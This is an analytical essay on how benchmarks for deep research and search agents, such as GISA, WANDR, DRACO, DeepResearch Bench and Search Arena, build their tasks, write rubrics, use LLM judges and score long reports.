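For GISA, Zhu and colleagues tried to collect questions that arose from natural curiosity. Fifteen graduate students in information retrieval browsed news sites, encyclopedias and other pages in ten subject areas and wrote down the questions that came to mind. For example, a student reading about President Yoon Suk Yeol might wonder whether martial law had any precedents in South Korea.

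The annotators then reshaped these questions so that a program could grade the answers. They turned the question about martial law into a request for a table of every South Korean president, with a column for whether each one declared it. A couple of sentences would have answered the original question. The table includes the precedents, but it also has a row for every president who never declared martial law.

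Of the 373 finished questions, 253 ask for a table. For these, the annotators had to name every column, choose which one to sort by and supply rules for breaking ties. Few people would specify this much when asking a question. Asta's users, for example, often mentioned a format only after seeing a first answer. The annotators also avoided questions whose answers were already collected on one page, although users have no reason to avoid such questions.

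The benchmark has advantages over answer-first puzzles. A person found and recorded the answer to every question using ordinary Google results, so all of them are solvable. Newer models may have memorised the stable answers, but 150 of the questions have answers that can change, and Zhu and colleagues promised to update these monthly. They also dropped any question that DeepSeek-V3.2 could answer perfectly from memory.

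At release in February 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest exact match, 19.30%, or 72 of the 373 questions. Its results varied with the form of the answer:

| Form of answer | Questions | Average items in the answer | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One item | 22 | 1 | 63.6% | – |
| Unordered set | 50 | 17 | 28.0% | 64.9% |
| Ordered list | 48 | 14 | 22.9% | 59.2% |
| Table | 253 | 46 | 13.0% | 65.2% by cell, 49.9% by row |

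Zhu and colleagues conclude that agents do much worse as the amount of information grows. Exact-match scores support this, but they would fall as answers get longer even if agents were equally accurate on every item. Agents score as high on tables, measured by F1 per cell, as they do on sets, measured by F1. Cells may be easier on average, since some hold only a name or a year, and F1 per row is lower. Even so, table questions seem to be less of a special weakness than the score of 13% suggests.

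Some of the failures are also due to formatting. Zhu and colleagues examined 50 of Claude's unsuccessful answers and found that 31.7% of the errors were failures to follow instructions, such as using the wrong column heading. About half were search errors, including not following links and not checking sources that disagreed. Only 3.2% came from misunderstanding the question, as one would expect when annotators have specified it so fully.

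OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research made about 70 searches per question and got an exact match on only 7.8% of questions. But its F1 on unordered sets was 63.0%, within two points of Claude's, so a reader might have found the two systems' answers about equally useful.

The recorded human searches suggest that Claude could improve recall by reading more of the results it already has before searching again. People made 3.5 searches per question and opened 19 pages, while Claude made 7.6 searches and opened fewer than five.

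### Grading without a reference list

Perplexity's *WANDR* has no fixed answer key. It contains 500 data-collection tasks based on patterns in the company's usage, and complements DRACO, the company's test of reports. One task requires the agent to find at least 70 American companies that announced a new chief executive or finance chief in March or April 2026. The agent must supply an official page about each appointment and another from a listing authority, so the task requires at least 140 records. The median task requires 245 records.

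Each record has to cite a page and quote the part that supports it. The grader merges duplicates. It also opens each cited page again, checks that the quotation appears there, and decides whether it supports every part of the claim. A correct company therefore gets full credit even if the question writer had never heard of it, which a fixed list can't guarantee.

Recall is measured against the number of items the task requests, so the agent mostly doesn't have to decide when it has found enough. If the task asks for 70 companies that changed their leadership that spring, the agent can stop at 70. A user with the same question won't know that 70 is a sensible number to ask for, and may want all of them.

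Perplexity's own system ranks first among the six systems. Its F1 is 0.363 when partly complete items get credit and 0.133 when an item counts only if all its records are right. Anthropic's system is second, with 0.249 and 0.072, and the other four score at most 0.121 and 0.035. With more computation, Perplexity's system reached 0.447 when partial credit was given.

A company that writes a test from its own users' requests has probably also built its product for those requests. The grader also uses Perplexity's service to fetch the cited pages, so a rival could be marked down for citing a page that it read but the service can't open. There is no evidence that this changed the ranking, and the code is public, so a rival with enough money can check.

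A long list with a link beside every item may still leave the reader with a lot of checking. Perplexity's system usually found a page that the grader could open, but 41.4% of its pages failed to meet some requirement of the task, and 57.5% of its quotations didn't support the whole claim. If the grader had checked only whether the agent retrieved suitable pages, the system's F1 would have been 0.531.

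### What an incomplete list is worth

Which agent scores better can depend on whether a test gives partial credit. On DeepSearchQA, GPT-5 got slightly more answers entirely right than Gemini 3 Pro Preview, though the difference was within the margin of error. GPT-5's F1 was lower because it more often found nothing. On WideSearch, the four models completed nearly the same share of tables, but their F1 scores differed by up to 16 points. A buyer who needs complete tables has little reason to pay for anything but the cheapest model, while one who can use partial tables has good reason to prefer GPT-5.6 Luna to Claude Opus 5.

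The right measure depends on what the person will do with the list. Exact match suits the student with sixteen universities to compare, or a company that must notify every owner of a faulty product. Low recall hardly matters to the lighthouse visitor, because 24 right answers are enough for nearly six months of weekends, but each of the six wrong answers could waste a Saturday.

One of OpenRouter's runs on WideSearch shows how much can depend on a single cell. The task was to list the abortion clinics that operated in 2024 within 65 miles of an address in Fresno, California, with their county, address, phone number and Saturday hours. The reference table has six clinics. The agent, limited to one round of searching, found three of them and got 14 of its 15 cells right:

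| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| F1 by cell | 2 × 14 / (15 + 30) | 0.62 |
| F1 by row | 2 × 2 / (3 + 6) | 0.44 |
| Exact match | – | 0 |

In the wrong cell, the agent gave Saturday opening hours for a clinic that is closed on Saturdays, according to the reference. Only one of the six was open that day, so someone who could travel only on Saturdays would have seen two options and might have gone to the closed one. That error would matter more to them than the three missing clinics. Someone who lived in Merced would care most about the missing Merced clinic. F1 by cell gives a wrong phone number the same weight as wrong opening hours.

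Designers can adjust F1 to favour recall or precision. In the lighthouse example, counting recall as twice as important as precision lowers the score from 0.69 to 0.63, and counting precision as twice as important as recall raises it to 0.75. Java and colleagues also let designers weight individual claims. But someone has to choose the weights, and the right choice can differ between two people who type the same request.

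Users can also notice wrong items more easily than missing ones. A reader who clicks on a doubtful lighthouse will soon discover that it is closed, but can't see from the list which 16 the agent left out. An agent that added "I found these 30 but didn't check Scotland thoroughly" would be much more useful than one that presented the same list as complete, but both would get the same F1 and exact-match scores.

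### When a choice becomes a filter

Even a complete and correct list may not be what the user wanted. One prompt in *DeepSearchQA* comes from a person looking to move to a new city. It asks the agent to find cities with an average house price below £200,000, narrow them to the five English ones with the most green space, then to the three of those with the highest employment, and drop any that introduced a clean air zone before 2024.

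Someone who was actually moving would weigh these things against one another. They might accept an average price of £205,000 for a city with much better parks, or decide that a clean air zone didn't matter once they learned that their car was exempt. They might also want to know that a city's average price isn't much help in choosing a neighbourhood. The prompt replaces these judgments with cut-offs because otherwise there would be no agreed list to score.

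Requests for judgment seem to be at least as common as requests for lists. *MiroEval* (2026) contains 100 research requests, 65 of them modelled on what people asked during a closed trial. Seventeen call for a decision or recommendation, 16 for a comparison, and 15 for listing and verifying facts. The designers chose the final mix, so these counts don't measure how often users make each kind of request.

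An agent needs the facts to give advice, and if it misses half of the affordable cities, it may recommend a bad choice. But someone deciding where to move also needs to know why one city suits them better than another, and a fully correct table of cities may not include that.

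## Turning real requests into benchmark tasks

Companies that run search agents hold millions of requests that call for advice as well as facts, such as which city to live in. Few of these would work as test questions without changes. A request may reveal the user's employer or illness, or depend on an earlier message. Graders may also disagree about what a good answer should contain. Perplexity had to solve these problems when it built its DRACO benchmark, and most of its solutions made the tasks less like what its users had typed.

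### From 1,000 requests to 100 tasks

*DRACO* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started with a random sample of 1,000 difficult English requests that people sent to Perplexity in September and October 2025. The researchers had no direct measure of difficulty, so they counted a request as difficult if the user gave the answer a thumbs-down or showed displeasure afterwards.

Selecting requests where users marked Perplexity's answer down is an easy way to find ones that a working product handles badly, and it keeps the test from filling up with tasks every agent can do. But it also skews the sample. People mark an answer down when it is wrong, but also when it is too long, or when they asked for something vague and got something other than what they wanted. The sample leaves out requests that Perplexity handled well, and many where the user didn't notice the agent's mistake, such as an invented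 figure beside a plausible link.

A language model then rewrote each request to remove personal information and reduce ambiguity. These steps were automated, and no analyst saw the original requests. Perplexity could therefore publish tasks based on private requests, but nobody outside the company can check how closely the tasks match what people typed.

Next, a series of prompts expanded the requests. Some prompts added context, such as a professional role for the user, a format for the answer, or the sources to consult. Others widened the scope to a longer period, more countries or more things to compare, so that a request about the pay of Google's chief executive might also cover Meta and Apple. The selected requests had gone badly, and Zhong and colleagues chose these additions because requests with more context and a clearer scope tended to turn out better on Perplexity.

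Another model then kept only the tasks that met three conditions: several experts would agree on what counts as a good answer, the scope was bounded, and the task took several steps of searching and reasoning. Grading the answers fairly requires the first condition, but it also removes requests that depend on taste or values, where good advisers would disagree. The team then drew 100 tasks to match the mix of subjects on Perplexity's service, and experts at the company checked them by hand.

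### One request, before and after

One of the published examples begins "tax efficient investing with irregular freelance income base on my situation". The rest of it asks how to divide money between retirement and education accounts, and whether to pay in early or spread the contributions out. Here is what the expansion did to it:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Person | A freelancer with an irregular income | A graphic designer in Toronto, aged 42, who earns 95,000 Canadian dollars a year |
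| Family | Not stated | Two children, aged 8 and 11 |
| Accounts | Retirement and education | Three named types of Canadian account, one with a spousal version |
| Cash reserve | Not stated | Enough for six months |
| Goal | Tax efficiency | The most after-tax wealth by 2032 |
| Length | 21 words | About 134 words |

The "before" version had already been through the privacy step, which may be why it mentions "my situation" without describing it, or the person may have described it earlier in the conversation. Either way, the designer in Toronto is presumably fictional. The longer request lets an agent start work at once, whereas an agent given the shorter one would first have to find out at least which country the person lived in, because tax rules and account types differ so much between countries.

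Expanding the request also meant choosing a goal. Someone with an irregular income might care more about getting through a bad winter than about their wealth in 2032. The new version is detailed, but it still omits important information. It includes a question about whether to use a spousal retirement account but doesn't mention a spouse or the spouse's income, which the answer depends on heavily.

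Other requests changed much less. A question about what makes a company director "independent" under the Nasdaq stock exchange's rules stayed almost the same but was rewritten in full sentences. *DRACO* describes its tasks as closely mirroring real research needs and how people use these agents. That description seems fair for the tasks' subjects, but a language model supplied much of the wording, scope and personal circumstances.

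### Rubrics that the maker's system couldn't pass easily

Perplexity and a partner company recruited 26 specialists, including lawyers, financial analysts and medical professionals, to write the rubrics. One expert spent 45 to 60 minutes drafting each rubric with a language model's help, and a second expert proposed changes. The rubrics average 39 criteria. About half of these check facts, and the rest cover the depth of the analysis, the presentation and the citations. Of the 3,934 criteria, 415 deduct points for faults. An answer can lose 500 points for a dangerous medical recommendation, but it gains at most 20 for any single correct fact.

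The experts never saw the original request and wrote their rubric for the expanded task. The rubric therefore lists what a specialist would want from a report on that subject, and it may leave out whatever made the original user unhappy.

Before accepting a rubric, the team ran Perplexity Deep Research on the task. If the system scored above 90%, the team sent the rubric back to its author for revision, as happened for about 45% of the tasks. These revisions leave room for better systems to score higher, but they also make the scores depend partly on how demanding the experts made the revised rubrics.

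Three LLM judges graded the same reports:

| System | Gemini 3 Pro as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research (Claude Opus 4.6) | 70.5% | 75.5% | 50.4% |
| Perplexity Deep Research (Claude Opus 4.5) | 67.2% | 70.3% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search | 59.8% | 70.1% | 42.7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 59.0% | 61.4% | 37.8% |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 52.1% | 49.4% | 31.7% |
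| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 46.7% | 58.7% | 31.9% |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 41.9% | 41.7% | 25.3% |

Perplexity's system came first under every judge on the company's own benchmark. The design worked against the system in two ways. The requests came from its own failures, and the experts revised the rubrics it passed too easily. Other features probably helped it, because Perplexity built its product for this stream of requests and the additions to the tasks follow what works on its service. The comparison with Claude Opus 4.6 is the most informative, because Perplexity's best entry runs on the same model. That entry's lead of 5 to 11 points, depending on the judge, must come from how Perplexity organizes the searching and writing.

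Zhong and colleagues report that the ranking was stable across judges, which is true of the top four systems but not further down. OpenAI's o3 system beats Claude Opus 4.5 by five points when Gemini is the judge and loses by nine when the judge is another Claude model.

With Gemini as the judge, Perplexity's best system scored 90.3% for presentation but 67.9% for factual accuracy and 64.6% for citations. It scored 90.2% on law and 58.1% on requests for something hard to find, such as who designed the treehouses for a 2008 exhibition at a botanical garden. The second score was eight points below that of Claude Opus 4.6 on its own, but with 100 tasks spread over ten subjects, a few tasks could account for a gap of that size.

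### Borrowing only the topics

A benchmark can also base its mix of topics on a log without using the logged requests as tasks. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu et al., 2025) began with 96,147 queries to a chatbot with web search. A language model picked out 44,019 that called for several rounds of searching, some analysis and a report, and sorted them into 22 topics. The team used the result to decide how many of the benchmark's 100 tasks each topic should get, then asked people with doctorates or more than five years' experience in the field to write the tasks, half in Chinese and half in English.

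The log therefore determined the tasks' topics, but experts chose what to ask and how to word it. If many users asked about personal finance, the benchmark would have several finance tasks, but these might resemble an analyst's assignments more than the users' questions. Du and colleagues partly intended this, since they set out to test the upper limits of what agents can do.

For *LiveResearchBench*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025) asked office workers, academics and members of the public what they would ask a deep research agent, rather than drawing on logs. They used the replies to decide on the mix of tasks, and experts drafted the questions. The team then had two deep research systems, from OpenAI and Google, list what needed clarifying in the drafts. The experts used these lists to settle the scope, audience and format of each question. Writing and checking the 100 tasks took over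 1,500 hours.

One task is to write a report on the history of artistic styles. The prompt lists the periods to cover, specifies undergraduate readers, and requires the structure of a formal academic report. People do sometimes write requests like this, especially when passing on an assignment. But the drafts with the two systems' questions attached would also have made an interesting test, because the questions show what information a capable agent considers missing. The finished benchmark already includes the answers, so an agent gets no credit for knowing to ask those questions.

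The same choice affects the grading. GPT-5 wrote a checklist for each question, and experts corrected it. For a question about the size of the American market for business AI services in 2024 and 2025, the checklist covers whether the report gives figures for both years and sticks to the United States. A report can meet every item by following instructions closely. Grok-4 Heavy had the highest checklist score of the 17 systems, 89.3%, but barely beat a baseline system when judges compared the depth of the analysis. Wang and colleagues conclude that most systems are "deep searchers, not deep researchers". The 17 systems' average scores on four measures that exclude depth ranged from 61.6 to 73.7, and GPT-5 with ordinary web search came within a point of the highest.

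### Everyday questions from volunteers

The questions people asked *SearchArt*'s online agent, which Huawei Cloud developed, are closer to ordinary use. In one example from the paper, someone with little desk space wonders whether to replace two 27-inch monitors with one 32-inch monitor for programming, spreadsheets and occasional gaming. The person also wants to know about models due out soon and what owners say about them. A benchmark writer wouldn't need to invent a persona for this request, because it already includes the person's own constraints.

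After each answer, the users rated how useful and accurate it was. Annotators kept questions whose answers had satisfied the user, the opposite of DRACO's rule. *SearchArt* therefore leaves out questions the agent couldn't handle, and may include some where the user was happy with a wrong answer. Because DRACO excludes ordinary questions that the agent answered well, it can't show whether a new agent has become worse at them.

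The annotators also dropped questions that one or two searches could answer and very subjective ones that no evidence could settle. Too few remained for training, so a language model wrote more in the same style. People removed those that sounded artificial, and the developers discarded any that a model answered differently on repeated attempts. This last check removes badly formed questions, but it may also remove questions on which sensible people would disagree, such as which monitor to buy.

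All this work went into training data rather than a public test. The main results for the trained agent are on BrowseComp, two related benchmarks, WideSearch and DeepResearch Bench. These results don't show whether the agent serves people with everyday questions any better.

### Growing a research task from a simple question

Wang and colleagues, in *From Simple QA to Deep Research* (August 2026), automate nearly everything. They start with short factual questions from NQ-Open, a collection that goes back to real Google searches. GPT-5.5 plays three parts in a repeating cycle:

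1. As the explorer, it searches the web for an answer and keeps a record of everything it finds.
2. As the formalizer, it arranges the relevant findings as a network of research steps, and writes checkpoints for each step that a judge can mark as met or not.
3. As the challenger, it looks for findings that the network doesn't yet use, and writes a harder question that includes some of them.

The cycle stops when the network stays the same for two rounds in a row, which takes an average of 14 rounds and 265 tool calls, such as searches. The new material in each question comes from what the explorer has already found, so the task should be solvable, and each checkpoint has a source. The team kept the 500 tasks with the largest networks. Three researchers spent 182 hours reviewing 100 of them and judged every task meaningful and every checkpoint reliable.

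One seed question was "who has the most followers on the twitter". Repeated runs of the method shifted it toward the reasons for the leader's popularity, how recommendation algorithms work and comparisons with other platforms. The person who typed it presumably just wanted a name, so the method kept almost nothing of the original request except its topic. None of the reviewers' eleven questions covered whether anybody would ask for the finished report. The rubric may also omit good points that GPT-5.5 never found, in which case another agent could get no credit for finding them.

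### Realism against consistent grading

All these teams except SearchArt's developers made their requests clearer than most users would, and with good reason. If a task asks only how large the AI market is, one agent may write about the United States and another about the world, so a judge comparing their reports would be comparing answers to different questions. *LiveResearchBench* argues that many questions in DeepResearch Bench have this fault, and that even the same model may interpret them differently from one run to the next. Its later conference version still lists freedom from ambiguity as one of three essential principles.

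Clear tasks may also be more realistic, because people usually have something definite in mind. A freelancer, for example, knows which country they live in and may have told the agent last week. A task with the missing facts added could reflect that person's need better than the request as written, provided the added facts are correct.

However, fully specified tasks don't test whether an agent can work out what someone needs, which is part of its job. Agents usually treat a vague request as complete, and can produce a well-cited report on the wrong question. Adding more clear tasks to a benchmark won't reveal this fault. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their additions risk "over-specifying tasks and dampening the natural variability of user queries". They also note that each task allows only one turn, so an agent can't ask for missing information.

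The cost of leaving tasks vague may be smaller than it seems when the aim is to compare systems. Suppose that luck in guessing the intended meaning typically moves an agent's score on a single task by 20 points up or down. Over 100 tasks, much of this luck cancels out:

> typical error in the average = 20 / √100 = 2 points

For the difference between two agents, the figure is about 3 points. The gap between Perplexity's best system and Gemini Deep Research on DRACO was 11.5 points, well above that figure. But a developer trying to detect a one-point improvement would need clear tasks or thousands of vague ones.

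The calculation assumes that a judge can tell whether an agent guessed correctly what the user meant, which is the harder problem. The user would know, but researchers working from a log can't ask them. The tax question doesn't name a country, so an expert writing a rubric for it has to choose one, and an agent that chose a different country fails for no good reason.

Wang and colleagues avoid part of this problem in *From Simple QA to Deep Research* by writing three versions of every task and grading them with the same rubric. One version gives detailed hints about what to analyse, another is a short everyday question, and the third is only a report title. Across ten models, scores were about 0.16 lower on the everyday version than on the detailed one, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.6 Terra led by 0.03 on the detailed version, but five models scored within 0.01 of one another on the everyday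 version.

This keeps the grading consistent and still shows how scores change without the guidance. But I doubt the whole drop means worse service. The rubric comes from the detailed version, so an agent given the short question loses points for leaving out a comparison it was never asked to make. Some readers would miss that comparison, while others would prefer a shorter report.

### Privacy, changing facts and renewal

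The details that make a request answerable often also identify the person who made it. A neighbour would recognise a 42-year-old designer in Toronto with children aged 8 and 11. When a company removes such details, the request becomes vaguer, and the company has to invent replacements before anyone can grade an answer. Some of the ambiguity that DRACO's expansion removes may therefore come from its own privacy step.

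Du and colleagues removed user names, network addresses and session records from their log. A query can still identify someone who mentions their own name or street, but the team used only topic counts from the log, so publishing the tasks exposes very little. LiveResearchBench and SearchArt collected questions from volunteers, which avoids the problem, but volunteers are unlikely to offer questions that embarrass them.

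Facts also change after a benchmark appears. The Toronto task refers to both "the next 7 years" and wealth by 2032. These time frames matched in 2025 but won't for an agent that reads the task in 2027. Tax rules may also have changed by then, which matters because about half of DRACO's criteria check particular facts. LiveResearchBench puts a date placeholder in its questions and fills it in on the day of the test. Many of its checklist items require a report to give a figure but don't specify the correct value, so they don't go out of date. But a report can pass such an item with a wrong number, which a separate check of the citations has to catch.

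*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) describes two other approaches. DeepResearchGym uses fixed web pages, which makes experiments repeatable. Mind2Web 2 has 130 everyday tasks whose answers change over time, and it uses an AI agent to check the answers and their sources.

The other remedy is to keep writing new tasks. Java and colleagues designed LiveDRBench to accept new problems as the web and the models changed. Zhong and colleagues say that software could repeat most of their process on newer requests. Most of the effort would go into the rubrics. An expert takes 45 to 60 minutes to draft each one, so another 100 tasks would require 75 to 100 hours before any review or revision. The method that grows tasks from simple questions needs no experts, and ten runs from the same seed produced final questions that shared only about a fifth of their vocabulary.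 Its developers say that using a leading model for every round is costly.

Judges need replacing as well. By September 2026, Gemini 3 Pro, the main judge for DRACO, was no longer available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports using Claude Opus 4.6 instead, and notes that the scores aren't directly comparable with the original ones. As of June 2026, Steel.dev lists Claude Mythos 5 at 86.4% under that judge, compared with Perplexity's 70.5% a few months earlier. The difference may not all be progress, because the same leaderboard gives two very different scores for Claude Opus 4.8, 80.4% in Anthropic's own test with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge and 58.8% in OpenRouter's test with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. To measure progress, someone would have to grade the old reports again with the new judge.

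## Scoring long reports, and whether users agree with the scores

A DRACO score is a share of the points on a rubric, and many other tests of long reports work in a similar way. A judge decides which criteria a report meets, and the score is

> score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, so a report that "meets" it loses points. A result below 0 counts as 0, so every score lies between 0 and 1.

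Suppose a rubric for the parent planning a Saturday in Plymouth gives 10 points for an outing that suits both children, 5 for an alternative if it rains and 5 for ticket prices. It subtracts 10 for sending the family somewhere closed that day. One report suggests a good outing and a museum in case of rain, but it omits the prices, and the museum doesn't open on Saturdays. It scores (10 + 5 − 10) / (10 + 5 + 5), or 25%. A report that gave only ticket prices would also score 25%, though on a dry day the family would much prefer the first report.

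If a report suggested only the closed museum, the sum would be −25%, which counts as 0. A blank report also scores 0, so a harmful report can get the same score as a useless one.

### Rubrics that people write

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same formula in *ResearchRubrics*. Their weights run from −5 to 5, a partly met criterion earns half its weight, and they state no lower limit for the score. They wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 prompts, which took more than 2,800 hours. They did not use a language model to draft any of them, because people who correct a model's draft may stay too close to it.

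One example in ResearchRubrics starts as a misspelled question about whether social media is good or bad for us and, after two reviews, becomes a request for evidence on both sides in each area of society. DRACO's expansion does much the same, but ResearchRubrics keeps some vague prompts and labels them. The vaguest group includes requests like one from someone who wants a career with strong growth and asks what to consider.

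Gemini Deep Research beat OpenAI's system by 71.2% to 69.8% on the fully specified prompts, but OpenAI's led by 64.9% to 63.0% on the vaguest. Neither gap is large enough to settle which system is better, since the 101 prompts were split into three groups. Perplexity's system came third in both groups, with about the same score in each. All three systems lost many points on things a prompt didn't ask for but an informed reader would expect, such as the side effects of a medical treatment.

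Nine people also graded the reports, and Sharma and colleagues compared their verdicts with those of LLM judges. They calculated F1 for each possible verdict and averaged the results. The average was between 0.72 and 0.76 when the only verdicts were "met" and "not met", but fell to between 0.53 and 0.57 when "partly met" was added. Some of that fall is expected with a third verdict, because random guessing would get about 0.5 with two equally common verdicts and 0.33 with three. The rest suggests that people and models disagree about what counts as partly meeting a criterion.

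Removing half credit can raise a report's score, because a partial fault then counts as no fault. In the social media example, a report earns 5 of 8 possible points but makes some sweeping claims without sources, which partly matches a fault worth −4. With half credit, it loses 2 points and scores 3/8, or 38%. Without half credit, it loses nothing and scores 5/8, or 63%.

Agreement between judges and people also depends on how the criteria are worded. Adding short examples raised agreement by one to four points. Having a language model expand the criteria lowered it by 15 to 22 points, which is a good reason to be careful with the many benchmarks that use model-generated rubrics.

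### Scores relative to another report

Du and colleagues took a different approach in DeepResearch Bench, because LLM judges that read one report at a time tended to give them all high marks. Their first scheme, RACE, measures the quality of a report against a reference report on the same task:

1. The judge decides how much comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability should each count for the task.
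2. It writes detailed criteria under each of these headings and gives them weights.
3. It reads the new report and the reference together and marks both on every criterion.
4. The final score is the new report's weighted mark divided by the sum of the two reports' marks.

If the new report gets 8 out of 10 and the reference gets 9, the score is 8 / (8 + 9), or 47%. A report as good as the reference gets 50%, and a perfect 10 against the same reference would get only 53%. Gemini Deep Research led the original results with 48.9%, so its reports did nearly as well as the reference reports.

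Gemini Deep Research also wrote the reference reports, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge. Sharma and colleagues object that this is circular. Du and colleagues tried three other judges, from OpenAI and Anthropic, which agreed with human experts almost as often as Gemini did. That makes the choice of judge less worrying, but a good report that organizes its subject differently from the reference might still lose marks. The references, from April 2025, are also getting old, but the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), which describes a new research agent, still uses them.

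To check RACE against people, Du and colleagues had three experts rate reports by four agents on each of 50 Chinese tasks. RACE gave the higher score to the report the experts preferred in 71.3% of pairs, while the experts agreed with one another on 68.4%.

A judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other without being better at judging reports. Suppose each expert independently sides with the prevailing expert view on 80% of pairs. Two experts would then agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, while a judge that always took the prevailing view would agree with each of them 80% of the time. On this rough model, RACE is about as reliable as one more expert. Du and colleagues left out 13 of the 50 tasks when they calculated how well scores matched within a task, because the experts' ratings on those tasks were so inconsistent.

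Their second scheme, FACT, checks citations. A model extracts each claim that has a link, removes duplicates, fetches the page and decides whether it supports the claim. Du and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash for this, because they considered it capable enough and it costs less than the model that judges the reports. FACT reports both the share of citations that hold up and the average number that do:

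| System | Citations that support the claim | Supported citations per report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 93.7% | 32 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 81.4% | 111 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 41 |

Gemini's reports contained more than three times as many supported citations as Perplexity's, but also far more unsupported ones. A link for a trivial fact counts as much as one for the main conclusion, and claims without links don't affect either total.

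### A checklist that changes the ranking

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* builds a benchmark called FINDER from the same 100 tasks. Seven experts lengthened the prompts to specify such things as length, scope and format, and wrote three to five checklist items for each, 419 in total. The developers scored each system's reports with both RACE and the checklist. These are five of the 13 entries:

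| System | RACE score | Checklist items passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 51.0 | 63.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 48.3 | 66.6% |
| o3 Deep Research | 46.3 | 57.5% |
| MiroFlow, in English | 42.2 | 72.2% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 30.1 | 67.5% |

Tongyi DeepResearch ranks last of the 13 entries on RACE but second on the checklist. Across all 13, the rank correlation between the two scores is only about 0.32, even though the tasks are the same. A buyer could therefore choose a different agent depending on which score they read.

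The checklist is reliable in the usual sense that different graders give similar results. Gemini 2.5 Flash and human experts agreed closely about which items passed on the reports of two agents, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of 0.80 for one and 0.87 for the other. But people can agree that a report has a section on risks without agreeing that the section is good. The most common failure the developers found in the reports was invented material that looked professional, which made up 19% of all failures, and some of it could pass a checklist.

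Longer rubrics leave less out. DeepResearch Bench II, a successor to the original benchmark, has about 71 criteria per task. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) has about 306, derived from networks of related facts in Wikipedia. The criteria measure how many branches of a subject a report covers and how far it follows each one. The best of 16 agents scored 57% overall. The rubric tests coverage in detail, but a reader with one practical question may not want a report that covers 306 points.

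Coverage also doesn't guarantee a sound argument. *RubricAtlas* (2026) derives its criteria from the kinds of analysis that recur in expert reports, but it leaves the validity of the argument out of the combined score because its rules for judging validity need more testing. Some errors are hard to see in a finished report. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that find conflicting sources and rely on whichever they read first. A judge who sees only the report may not learn that the sources conflicted.

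### What voters prefer

In Search Arena, the judge is the person who asked the question. Visitors cast 12,652 votes between pairs of answers, and Miroyan and colleagues looked for features that the winning answers had in common. They used a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every system a strength and predicts each vote from the difference between the two strengths. They then added differences between the answers themselves, such as length:

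> chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(s + βx))

Here *s* is A's advantage in strength, *x* is how much more of the feature A's answer has, on a normalized scale, and *β* measures how strongly the feature is associated with winning.

Longer answers did better (*β* = 0.334), as did answers with more citations (0.209). On a sample of about 800 conversations, a model checked whether each cited page supported its claim. Answers with more supporting citations did better (0.285), and so did answers with more irrelevant ones (0.273). Between two equally strong systems, an answer with one unit more of supporting citations would win 57.1% of the time, compared with 56.8% for one unit more of irrelevant citations. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

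Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations. That may well be true, since few people open every link, but their analysis of the votes, which they call "purely correlational", doesn't prove it. A thorough agent reads more pages, writes more and adds more links, both supporting and irrelevant. If voters liked its answers for being thorough, both kinds of citation would get a positive coefficient even if nobody looked at the links. To learn whether the links themselves sway people, researchers would have to show voters the same answer with and without irrelevant links.

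Another part of the study suggests that votes do reflect the quality of the information. The team entered one Gemini model in the general Chatbot Arena both with and without search, and hid the citations so voters couldn't respond to the links. Overall, voters had no clear preference, but for factual lookups they preferred the version that could search.

Search Arena users' preference for longer answers doesn't show that readers of a twenty-page report would want a longer one. The answers averaged 168 words for lookups and 393 for analysis, so people may simply have wanted a paragraph instead of a sentence. The preference was also only about half as strong for lookups.

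The advantage of votes over rubrics is that the voter knows what the question meant. Someone who asked for a laptop can see that an answer recommends models they can't afford. But people usually ask because they don't know the answer, so they may not notice if a laptop's stated battery life is wrong. When three experts reviewed 100 of the votes, they agreed with the original voter 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement must come from voters' errors, and some from experts not knowing what the voter wanted.

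### Judges approved, and users had complaints

*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada et al., 2026) tested an agent called MyScholarQA with LLM judges and then with real users. The agent infers a profile of a researcher from papers they choose. When the researcher asks a question, it suggests ways to tailor the report, such as adding a section on metrics, and then makes the changes they accept.

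For the first test, the team paired research questions with simulated users, each based on one author's published papers. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as the judge, rated 97% of the statements in the best model's profiles as consistent with the papers they cited. When shown a profile, it picked the personalized suggestions over generic ones more than 91% of the time. MyScholarQA's reports also had the best scores for coverage, citation precision and citation recall among six systems, although the team could afford to test OpenAI's system on only ten questions.

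The team then interviewed 21 computer science researchers for 90 minutes each. They brought their own papers and questions, and explained their reactions aloud as they used the agent. They were satisfied with 73% of what they rated, so the judges weren't wrong to think the agent useful. Their complaints about the rest fell into patterns that the first test had missed:

| Output | Most common complaints |
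|---|---|
| Profile | Wrong terms for the person's field (28%); claims that apply to only some of their work (18%) |
| Suggestions | Too narrow (44%); off the topic of the question (24%) |
| Report | Too vague to be informative (38%); wrong format (25%); ignored part of a requirement (23%) |

The contrast with the judge's results is sharpest in an earlier pilot, where five students liked the personalized and generic suggestions about equally, at around 60% each. The judge's task was slightly different, to assess which suggestions suited the profile. A suggestion can suit a person's past work very well without helping with what they want to know today.

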